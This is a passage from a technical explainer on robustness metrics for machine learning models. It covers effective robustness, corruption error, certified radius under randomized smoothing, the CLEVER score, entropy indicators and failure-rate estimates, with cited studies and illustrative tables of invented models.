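Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. A picture's selection frequency among ten workers is only a rough estimate of how recognisable it is. The Flickr pool contained many ambiguous pictures, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck, so the matching paired clear pictures from the old set with ambiguous ones from Flickr. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this mismatch,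 they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cites another possible cause, a difference between the two sets in how many pictures fit more than one label.

So most of the drop came from harder pictures, but their difficulty does not fully justify it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the old and new ImageNet pictures about equally well. A classifier as robust as a person would therefore have lost little accuracy between the two sets.

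### Effective robustness

If baseline accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data well, a model may score high on shifted data only because it is accurate in general. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its baseline accuracy.

To calculate it, a researcher first collects standard models, meaning models trained without any special technique for robustness, and measures each one on both the baseline set and the shifted set. The researcher then fits a trend through the results. For any model f, the trend gives a predicted shifted accuracy β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ is accuracy on the baseline set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set. The effective robustness is

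ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the trend scores zero. Researchers usually fit the trend after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, because a straight line through raw percentages can give impossible predictions. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43% on the old set. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, and convert the prediction back to a percentage.

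In the following illustration, the trend is a plain straight line for simplicity: predicted accuracy = 1.3 × baseline accuracy − 36 points.

| Illustration (invented models) | Baseline | Shifted | Drop | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 68% | +6 points |
| Model Y | 90% | 79% | 11 points | 81% | −2 points |
| Model Z | 70% | 57% | 13 points | 55% | +2 points |

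Model Y is the most accurate on the shifted data, so a hospital that expects such data should prefer it, other things being equal. But Y does slightly worse on that data than is typical for models with similar accuracy on the original data, while X does much better than is typical for models similar to it. A developer would want to know how X was trained, since the same method might also lift a stronger model above the trend. Model Z has the largest drop of the three but better effective robustness than Y, because weaker models tend to lose more accuracy under this shift and Z lost less than expected.

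Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a model's shifted accuracy. They found that models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The training had lowered the models' baseline accuracy so much that the shifted accuracy predicted from it was very low, and the models exceeded that prediction.

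Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural photographs and videos, even when they helped with artificial blur or noise. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave small gains. On separately collected pictures, models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness. Quantity alone was not enough, since one model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored −0.23.

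A model's effective robustness score depends on the shift and on the reference models used to fit the trend. A different group of reference models would give a different trend, and a model that was above the old trend could be below the new one. Two effective robustness scores are comparable only if they are measured against the same trend.

### When the trend holds and when it fails

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models to see how widely such trends occur. R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years. Training a model for longer, on more data of the same kind or with different settings moved it along the line but not off it.

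Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty and each model a skill s, and a model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Undoing Φ (the "probit" scale) leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill. A second test set has a different μ and σ but the same s for each model. The rescaled accuracies on the two sets are therefore both straight-line functions of s, and so of each other. A harder set lowers the whole line, and the more skilful model still wins on both sets. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

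The argument assumes that all models find the same pictures hard. If models rely on different clues, and the shift makes only some of those clues unreliable, different models will find different pictures hard. Something like this may have happened with Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images, where the shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one.

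Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation can reverse. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, with different random starting points and for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they used a training method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. They found the same reversal, to varying extents, in four of five other data sets.

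A misleading clue can reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Suppose most boats in the training pictures are on water and most cars are on roads, while the shifted pictures show boats on trailers and cars on ferries. A model that relies more on the background will do better on the first set and worse on the second. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a clue can reduce the error on familiar data and increase it on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation.

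Earlier studies could easily have missed these cases. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for one fixed length of time and put all ten networks on a single plot, the reversal disappeared. Researchers who keep only the models with the best baseline accuracy can also miss reversals, because they discard the models that might do best on shifted data. Teney and colleagues say they don't know how common reversals are. They suggest informally that mild shifts preserve the upward trend and larger ones are more likely to break it.

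Anyone who reports effective robustness should therefore show how well the trend line fits. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, a model 3 points above the line is unusual. On Camelyon17, where models that are equally accurate at the original hospitals differ by 45 points at the new one, a 3-point difference could come from random initialization.

### When the training data cover much of the web

All these comparisons require knowing which data are new to the model. This was fairly easy when models learned from ImageNet alone, since a sketch or a blurred photograph was clearly unlike the training pictures. It is much harder for models like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, because those images may include a test picture or a close copy of it.

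Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the overlap using LAION-400M, a public collection of a similar size. One of their test sets, ImageNet-Sketch, contains drawings of the objects in ImageNet. About 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION was also more accurate on drawings with a duplicate in the collection, recognising up to 69% of them, compared with 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

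That correlation doesn't prove that the copies caused the high scores, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. To test whether they did, the researchers combined a reduced LAION collection of about 200 million images with ImageNet's training pictures. Then, for each test drawing, they removed every image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet training picture did, which took out 8.3 million images in total. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%.

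That 5-point fall is small compared with CLIP's effective robustness. A model trained only on ImageNet that matched the retrained CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to recognise about 14% of the drawings. The retrained CLIP scored about 30 points higher, even without the close matches in its training data. Training pictures similar to the test pictures therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

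Removing the close matches to a drawing of a dog left drawings of other animals in the training data, so the experiment does not show that CLIP can handle a kind of picture it was not trained on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that removing all sketches would require deciding whether to count borderline cases, such as a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

Overlap between training and test data can distort the baseline too. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.67% of the pictures in its standard test set. If those duplicates raise a model's baseline score and the shifted test set has no such overlap, the drop in score will look larger than it should.

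Another approach is to invent image distortions so odd that the web is unlikely to contain them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the distortions in an older test, ImageNet-C, are no longer new to web-trained models, because blur, noise and compression marks are common online. They designed six replacement distortions. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours, another covers it with stickers, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The set has over 130,000 images, covering 16 broad classes of object and five strengths of each distortion.

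Li and colleagues also tested how much difference familiarity makes, by training one large model on pictures with exactly these distortions.

| Accuracy of one model | Before training on the distortions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

They ran this test to prove that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. It also shows that contamination could badly mislead a buyer. A model trained on pictures with the stickers would score 43 points higher on such pictures, and the buyer could not detect the contamination from its score on undistorted ones.

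The evidence that the distortions are new to web-trained models is reasonable but indirect. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 compared with 40). Models also do worse on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues treat as a further sign, although a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. This is good evidence that current models can cope with some unfamiliar changes. But a clinic can't infer much from it about how a model will perform on images from its own cameras, because they don't produce distortions like LAION-C's mosaics. LAION-C is now public, so future web collections may include it, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

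Language models raise the same difficulty, because their training text may include the questions in a public test, often with the answers. A tester can change the names, numbers or wording of each question and see whether accuracy falls. A fall might mean the model had memorised the originals, but the altered questions might also be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were. Testing models whose training data predate the test can help show which explanation is right.

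| Illustration (invented models) | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the test was published | 70% | 67% | 3 points |
| Trained after the test was published | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The earlier model can't have been trained on the questions, so its 3-point drop suggests how much harder the altered ones are. The other 9 points of the later model's drop may come from memorisation. With only one model of each kind, the tester can't rule out that stronger models lose more on altered questions for some other reason. With a dozen earlier models of varying strength, the tester could fit a trend and check whether the later model falls below it, which would mean negative effective robustness. The trend would have to extend to models about as strong as the later one, which are the hardest to find among models that predate the test.

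## How is robustness turned into a number?

Suppose a hospital tests three image classifiers on clean pictures, on copies corrupted by blur or noise, and on copies with the most harmful perturbation of a fixed small size.

| Illustration (invented models): accuracy | Clean | Corrupted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 88% | 82% | 45% |
| Model C | 70% | 69% | 50% |

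Model A is the most accurate on clean pictures and model B on corrupted ones. Model C has the highest worst-case accuracy, and corruption lowers its accuracy the least. Each supplier could therefore quote a true figure that ranks its own model first.

### Performance drops

The performance drop used so far is an absolute one, in percentage points. The relative drop divides it by the baseline:

relative drop = (baseline performance − changed performance) / baseline performance.

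| Illustration: clean to corrupted | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 points | 15.8% | 5% to 20% |
| Model B | 6 points | 6.8% | 12% to 18% |
| Model C | 1 point | 1.4% | 30% to 31% |

Both drops rank C first here, but they can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses more points than one that falls from 50% to 42%, but a smaller share of its accuracy (11% against 16%). The absolute drop is more useful for planning, because it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 cases.

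Relative figures also depend on whether the tester calculates them from accuracy or error rate. Model A's 15-point drop reduces its accuracy by about a sixth but quadruples its error rate. A relative figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the two scores behind it.

A drop is a net figure, so Model C's one-point drop could mean that one picture in 100 went from right to wrong, or that eleven did while ten others went from wrong to right. Effective robustness is meant to account for how much accuracy comparable models lose, which neither kind of drop does.

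### Corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average over many of them mostly reflects the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tried to correct for this. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet:

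corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities).

The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The relative corruption error uses only the errors that the corruption adds. The tester subtracts each model's clean error rate at every severity before dividing. (The brackets in the 2019 formula are ambiguous on this point, but *DFM-X* (2023) writes them out.)

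We can apply both to the three invented models by using A as the reference and treating the corrupted column as one corruption at one severity.

| Illustration | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (reference) | 20/20 = 1.00 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Model B | 18/20 = 0.90 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Model C | 31/20 = 1.55 | 1/15 = 0.07 |

Model C makes 50% more mistakes than model A on corrupted pictures, yet its relative corruption error is one fifteenth of A's. A model with a low relative corruption error can therefore still make many mistakes.

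The two measures also gave different results on real models. ResNet-50, a network several years newer than AlexNet, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error of 76.7. By the relative measure, though, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in robustness between the two generations, and their plot suggests a slight decline. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate in general.

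The choice of reference model can change which of the compared models ranks first. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference model will do, even one that is always wrong, which is true if the aim is only to have a common scale. In the next illustration, one reference model makes few errors on pictures with changed brightness and many on pictures with fog, and the other gets every picture wrong.

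| Illustration (invented models) | Error, brightness | Error, fog | Mean ratio, first reference (20%, 90%) | Mean ratio, second reference (100%, 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 10% | 60% | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Model W | 20% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The first reference made few mistakes on brightness, so mistakes there count for more, and V gets the better score. W gets the better score when the second reference is used.

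The list of corruptions also implicitly gives some kinds of corruption more weight than others. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when models that resist one tend to resist the other. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are kinds of random noise, and their scores move closely together, at 80, 82 and 83 for ResNet-50 and 97, 97 and 100 for VGG-11, an older network. Making a model resist noise may therefore count three times in the overall score.

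Hendrycks and Dietterich's other metric, the flip probability, needs no correct answers. They turned each picture into a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the object slides sideways by one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

flip probability = (number of frames whose answer differs from that of the previous frame) / (number of steps between frames).

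Frames with random noise have no natural order, so each was compared with the clean picture instead. A flip probability of 5% can be interpreted without comparing it with another model's, but it measures only stability.

### Rewordings of a prompt

For a language model, the tester can reword the prompt (the instructions given to the model) while keeping the questions and the scoring the same. Each wording produces a score, and the spread of these scores is the measure of robustness.

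| Illustration (invented models) | Accuracy under five rewordings | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 82, 81, 80, 79, 78% | 80% | 4 points | 1.4 points |
| Model N | 91, 88, 84, 72, 65% | 80% | 26 points | 9.9 points |

A test with a single wording could put N eleven points above its average or fifteen below. The range is simple to read, but adding rewordings can widen it and never narrow it, so two ranges are comparable only if they come from the same set of rewordings. The standard deviation does not tend to grow this way. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the score varies even when the prompt stays the same. A tester should run one wording several times and compare that variation with the variation between wordings.

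A model's scores can have a small spread even when its answers are unstable. Model M's five scores are close together, but it may get different questions wrong under each wording. Its error rates add up to exactly 100%, so if it got no question wrong more than once, it would answer none correctly under all five wordings. If it instead kept failing on the same questions, it would answer up to 78% correctly every time. Unlike the spread, the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording distinguishes these two cases.

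That share is a worst-case measure. It is easy to compute here because the tester can try all five wordings, but an image has too many possible pixel changes to try them all.

### Worst-case accuracy and the smallest harmful perturbation

Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation δ no larger than ε:

robust accuracy(ε) = share of cases (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for all δ of size at most ε,

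where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and y is the correct answer. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, researchers often define the size as the largest change to any single value (written ℓ∞), or as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2). The definition and the value of ε both have to stay fixed for a comparison to be fair.

A tester can also find the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on each input and average these sizes over all inputs, instead of fixing the size in advance. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) describes this average as independent of the choice of ε. Inputs that the model already gets wrong are best counted as zero, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would have an infinite score, however bad its answers were.

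The average smallest harmful perturbation equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size ε. An input whose smallest harmful perturbation is 1.5 counts towards robust accuracy at every size up to 1.5 and at none beyond, so it adds 1.5 divided by the number of inputs to the area, the same amount it adds to the average. The next illustration assumes that the curve is a straight line between the sizes listed.

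| Illustration (invented models): robust accuracy at size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 85% | 45% | 5% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Model Q | 70% | 60% | 45% | 40% | 0% | 1.80 |

P and Q tie at perturbation size 2 and on average, but P is far better against small perturbations and Q against larger ones. A buyer who knows roughly what size to expect should ask for the whole curve.

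Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also object to measuring at a single size. Their metric, the adversarial hypervolume, is an area too, but the height of the curve is the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. At each size z, an attack looks for the perturbation that most reduces the margin by which the model prefers the correct class to the runner-up. If F(z) is the remaining margin, or zero once the model is wrong, the metric approximates

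∫ F(z) dz, from z = 0 to the largest size considered.

The hypervolume picks up weak defences that slow the loss of confidence without keeping the final answer correct, which robust accuracy would miss. But a model that is overconfident on every input starts with a higher curve. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of their stability metrics for a related reason, because models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The hypervolume is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one model when their confidence means roughly the same thing.

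Any such score also depends on what counts as a small change. Buzhinsky and colleagues used generative models, which produce realistic images, to search for harmful changes to a picture's content instead of its pixels. They compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks. Robustness to the realistic changes was associated with accuracy on clean pictures but not with robustness to pixel changes. This suggests that model A's 20% against pixel changes is a poor guide to its performance against the worst realistic changes.

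### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Testers usually estimate worst-case figures by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that makes the model fail. If it finds one of size 0.3, the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than 0.3. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had survived earlier attacks.

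An attack gives an upper bound on both the size of the smallest harmful perturbation and robust accuracy. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft measures adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under named attack methods at a fixed maximum perturbation size. A stronger attack can only raise that rate, so a supplier who uses a weak one will report a better result.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the model's answer to a given input. That size is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the answer. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify a safe input, so an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

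Suppose the worst-case figures for models B and C came from an attack, and the hospital then certifies as many pictures as it can.

| Illustration | Certified at this size | Survived the attack | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 38% | 45% | Between 38% and 45% |
| Model C | 30% | 50% | Between 30% and 50% |

C's five-point lead may be real, or it may only reflect an attack that was poorly suited to C. The two ranges overlap, so these tests do not show which model is more robust.

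### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, changes the model to make a certificate possible. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in each copy. It then runs the original model on every copy and returns the most common answer.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

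R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ undoes the cumulative normal curve. R is the certified radius. With two classes it reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

The proof rests on how far a perturbation can move the cloud of noisy copies. If the perturbation is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most copies keep their answers. Cohen and colleagues worked out which original model would lose the most support for its answer, and it turned out to be one that divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Even for that model, the share of copies with the old answer is

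Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − size of perturbation/σ).

If σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, a perturbation of size 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the copies with the old answer, which is still a majority. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a size of 0.64, which is the certified radius.

In practice, nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture through the classifier and used the results to estimate a lower bound on p₁ with 99.9% confidence, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. They reported certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r.

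| ℓ2 radius r | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Guaranteeing a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network these classifiers are built on, correctly classified 76% of clean ImageNet pictures.

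A certified radius is also easy to overrate. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a change of 8 levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixel values, but it does not cover brightening a whole 224 by 224 picture by a single level, which no one would notice. The picture has about 150,000 colour values, so changing them all by one level gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Certificates of this kind are useful against an attacker who adds fine-grained changes, but they offer almost nothing for changes in lighting or camera angle.

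Sampling adds two further limits. First, with 100,000 copies, even a model that gave the same answer to every possible image would get a certified radius of only about 4σ, because the sample can't show that p₁ is exactly 1. Certified accuracy drops to zero beyond that radius whether or not the model is vulnerable there. Second, the smoothed classifier in everyday use draws far fewer copies and abstains when the vote is close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. An attacker can force more abstentions while staying inside the certified radius, and abstentions can cause problems, as they did for the Thai patients whose photographs were rejected.

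Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that anyone could prove from p₁ and p₂ alone, but a particular classifier's true robust radius may be larger. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) states the relation as 0 ≤ certified radius ≤ robust radius.

Some researchers summarize a test set by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this practice. One reason for caution is that R grows without limit as p₁ approaches 1, so a few easy pictures can dominate the average. For example, a classifier with a radius of 2.4 on one picture and zero on three others averages 0.6, even though it fails on most of them, while a classifier with a radius of 0.5 on all four averages only 0.5.

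### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

Smoothing certifies only smoothed classifiers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a score for any large network that would not depend on a particular attack. Their starting point is a proven bound. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If c is the chosen class and j another one, the answer can't switch to j until the perturbation has used up the gap between their scores. The smallest harmful perturbation is therefore at least

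(score of c − score of j) / L,

where L is the steepest rate at which that gap can change near the image, and the tester takes the lowest value over all classes j. If the gap is 2 and it can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 changes the answer.

Computing L for a large network is impractical, so Weng and colleagues sample random points around the image, measure the slope at each, and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope from the sample. The result is the CLEVER score.

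Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample takes an undefended network and adds a step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network still works and is just as easy to attack. But the rounding step's graph is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so practically all the sampled slopes are zero. CLEVER therefore scores the network as if its answer never changed.

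The proof behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The function then satisfies the conditions of the proof, but random samples will almost never land on a ramp if the ramps are narrow enough. He added that digital computers round every number anyway, and that CLEVER gives no warning when rounding has made the estimate wrong.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is for designers who can see inside the network and can therefore ignore the rounding step when calculating slopes. They tested this on a large network with 100 ImageNet pictures and two input treatments that hide slopes, measuring the distance to the runner-up class. The average score was 0.142 without treatment, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so hiding the slopes no longer raised the score.

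The reply works for staircases the designer knows about, which Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't help with unnoticed ones or turn the estimate into a guarantee. Weng and colleagues also show that their average scores are below the perturbation sizes that a strong attack found. A true lower bound must pass that check, but so would many estimates that are too high, because the attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction.

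ISO/IEC's draft describes a later method of the same type and says that testers should use it only to compare models, never to assess one in absolute terms. This restriction is sensible but may not go far enough. If the slopes of one of two models are hidden from the method, that model will score better even if it is no more robust than the other.

### Does low entropy suggest robustness?

The draft also suggests a much cheaper indicator. Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and Shannon entropy measures how evenly those probabilities spread:

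H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes.

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 prediction has 0.08 bits. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

If lower entropy is taken to mean greater robustness, a less robust model can rank above a more robust one. For example, a hypothetical retinal model assigns 99% probability to "healthy" for a clear photograph of a healthy eye, but 99% to "diseased" after the photograph is slightly blurred. Its entropy is 0.08 bits both times, even though the second answer is wrong. Another model assigns 70% probability to "healthy" for both photographs. Its answer is correct and stable, but its entropy is higher, at 0.88 bits.

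A developer can even lower the entropy without changing any answers. Multiplying the second model's class scores by five raises 70% to 98.6% and reduces the entropy to 0.11 bits. In the bound behind CLEVER, the same multiplication makes both the gap and the slope five times larger, so the distance to the nearest mistake doesn't change.

Low entropy doesn't show that a model is robust, because a model can be confidently wrong. The draft's reasoning has some merit, since a small change to the input is often enough to change a prediction near 50–50. A rise in entropy on new images may also be a useful warning when no correct answers are available, but the draft's claim is about the level of entropy, not a rise in it.

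The draft's other suggestion, Monte Carlo dropout, has the same weakness. The tester runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats low variation between the runs as a sign of robustness, but the runs can all give the same wrong answer.

### How often a stated property fails

As a middle course between average and worst-case accuracy, a tester can state a property the model should have and measure how often it fails. In CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software, the property might be that a typing error does not change the answer. The metric is

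failure rate = failed tests / all tests.

ISO/IEC's draft would call a system robust to typing errors if this rate is below a threshold set in advance. The rate describes only the sentences and typing errors that the tester used. Even if the system passes every test, the true rate may not be zero. After n independent tests without a failure, it could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is three failures per thousand after a thousand tests.

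Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply the same idea to very rare failures. The tester supplies a property function s(x), which is zero or more when input x violates the property, and a probability distribution p(x) over the inputs to consider. The metric is the probability of a violation:

I = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For an image classifier, s(x) could be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and p(x) could make every perturbation up to a certain size equally likely.

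If one input in a billion violates the property, random sampling needs billions of trials to find it. Webb and colleagues instead estimate the probability in stages. They draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% closest to violating the property. From those they generate 10,000 new inputs that are at least as close, keep the closest 10% again, and repeat until the inputs violate the property. If this takes nine full stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

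One test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of its 500 stated properties could fail and the other 328 could not. The staged method classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, and even with ten billion samples it missed eight of the rarest failures.

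In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits was trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1 in each pixel. During training, its robustness to perturbations of 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to perturbations of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds, which a developer who measured only the smaller sizes would have missed.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy. They propose that a network should instead be robust with at least a stated probability over realistic inputs. The argument is convincing for inputs that arise by chance, provided their distribution is known well enough to specify. It fails against an attacker, who chooses the input and may be able to try repeatedly. Webb and colleagues concede that harmful inputs can occupy a region too small for their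 method to find, and that the distance to the nearest harmful input may matter more than their probability when there is an effective adversary.

### Which numbers can stand alone

| Metric | What must stay fixed | Meaning without a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance measure, baseline data, changed data | Yes, beside the baseline score |
| Mean or relative corruption error | Corruptions, severities, reference model | No, it compares a model with the reference |
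| Flip probability | Sequences of altered inputs | Yes, for stability only |
| Spread across rewordings | Questions, scoring, set of rewordings | Yes, for that set |
| Robust accuracy | Type and size of perturbation, attack | Yes, as an upper bound if it comes from an attack |
| Mean smallest perturbation | Definition of size, attack | Barely, since few people can picture the distance |
| Certified accuracy | Definition of size, radius, noise level, confidence | Yes, as a guarantee within the radius |
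| Adversarial hypervolume | Range of sizes, confidence scale, attack | No |
| CLEVER score | Definition of size, sampling procedure | No |
| Failure rate | Property and set of tests | Yes, for those tests |
| Probability of violation | Property and distribution of inputs | Yes, if the distribution is realistic |

A pass mark makes sense only for a number that can be interpreted on its own, and the choice of number can determine which model passes. If the hospital allows accuracy to drop by at most 5 points under corruption, only model C passes, although it misreads almost a third of all pictures. If the hospital instead requires 80% accuracy on corrupted pictures and 40% in the worst case, only model B passes.

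## What does a developer need from a robustness metric?

A hospital can reject a model because its score is too low, but a single score gives the model's developer little help in deciding what to change. Suppose a developer tests an image classifier under four conditions and has two possible fixes.

| Illustration (invented classifier): accuracy | Noise | Blur | Fog | Compression | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
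| Before | 60% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| With the first fix | 80% | 80% | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| With the second fix | 60% | 90% | 92% | 78% | 80% |

Both fixes raise the mean by 5 points, but only the first improves performance in the weakest condition. With the second, the classifier still gets two in five noisy pictures wrong.

The second fix may still be the better choice, because the mean gives all four conditions equal weight and real inputs rarely arrive in equal shares. If 40% of the pictures in use are noisy and the other conditions make up 20% each, accuracy is 80% with the first fix and 76% with the second. If only 10% are noisy and the others make up 30% each, the figures are 80% and 84%. The developer needs the four separate scores to work this out, and could also use them to decide what to work on next, which after the first fix would be compression.

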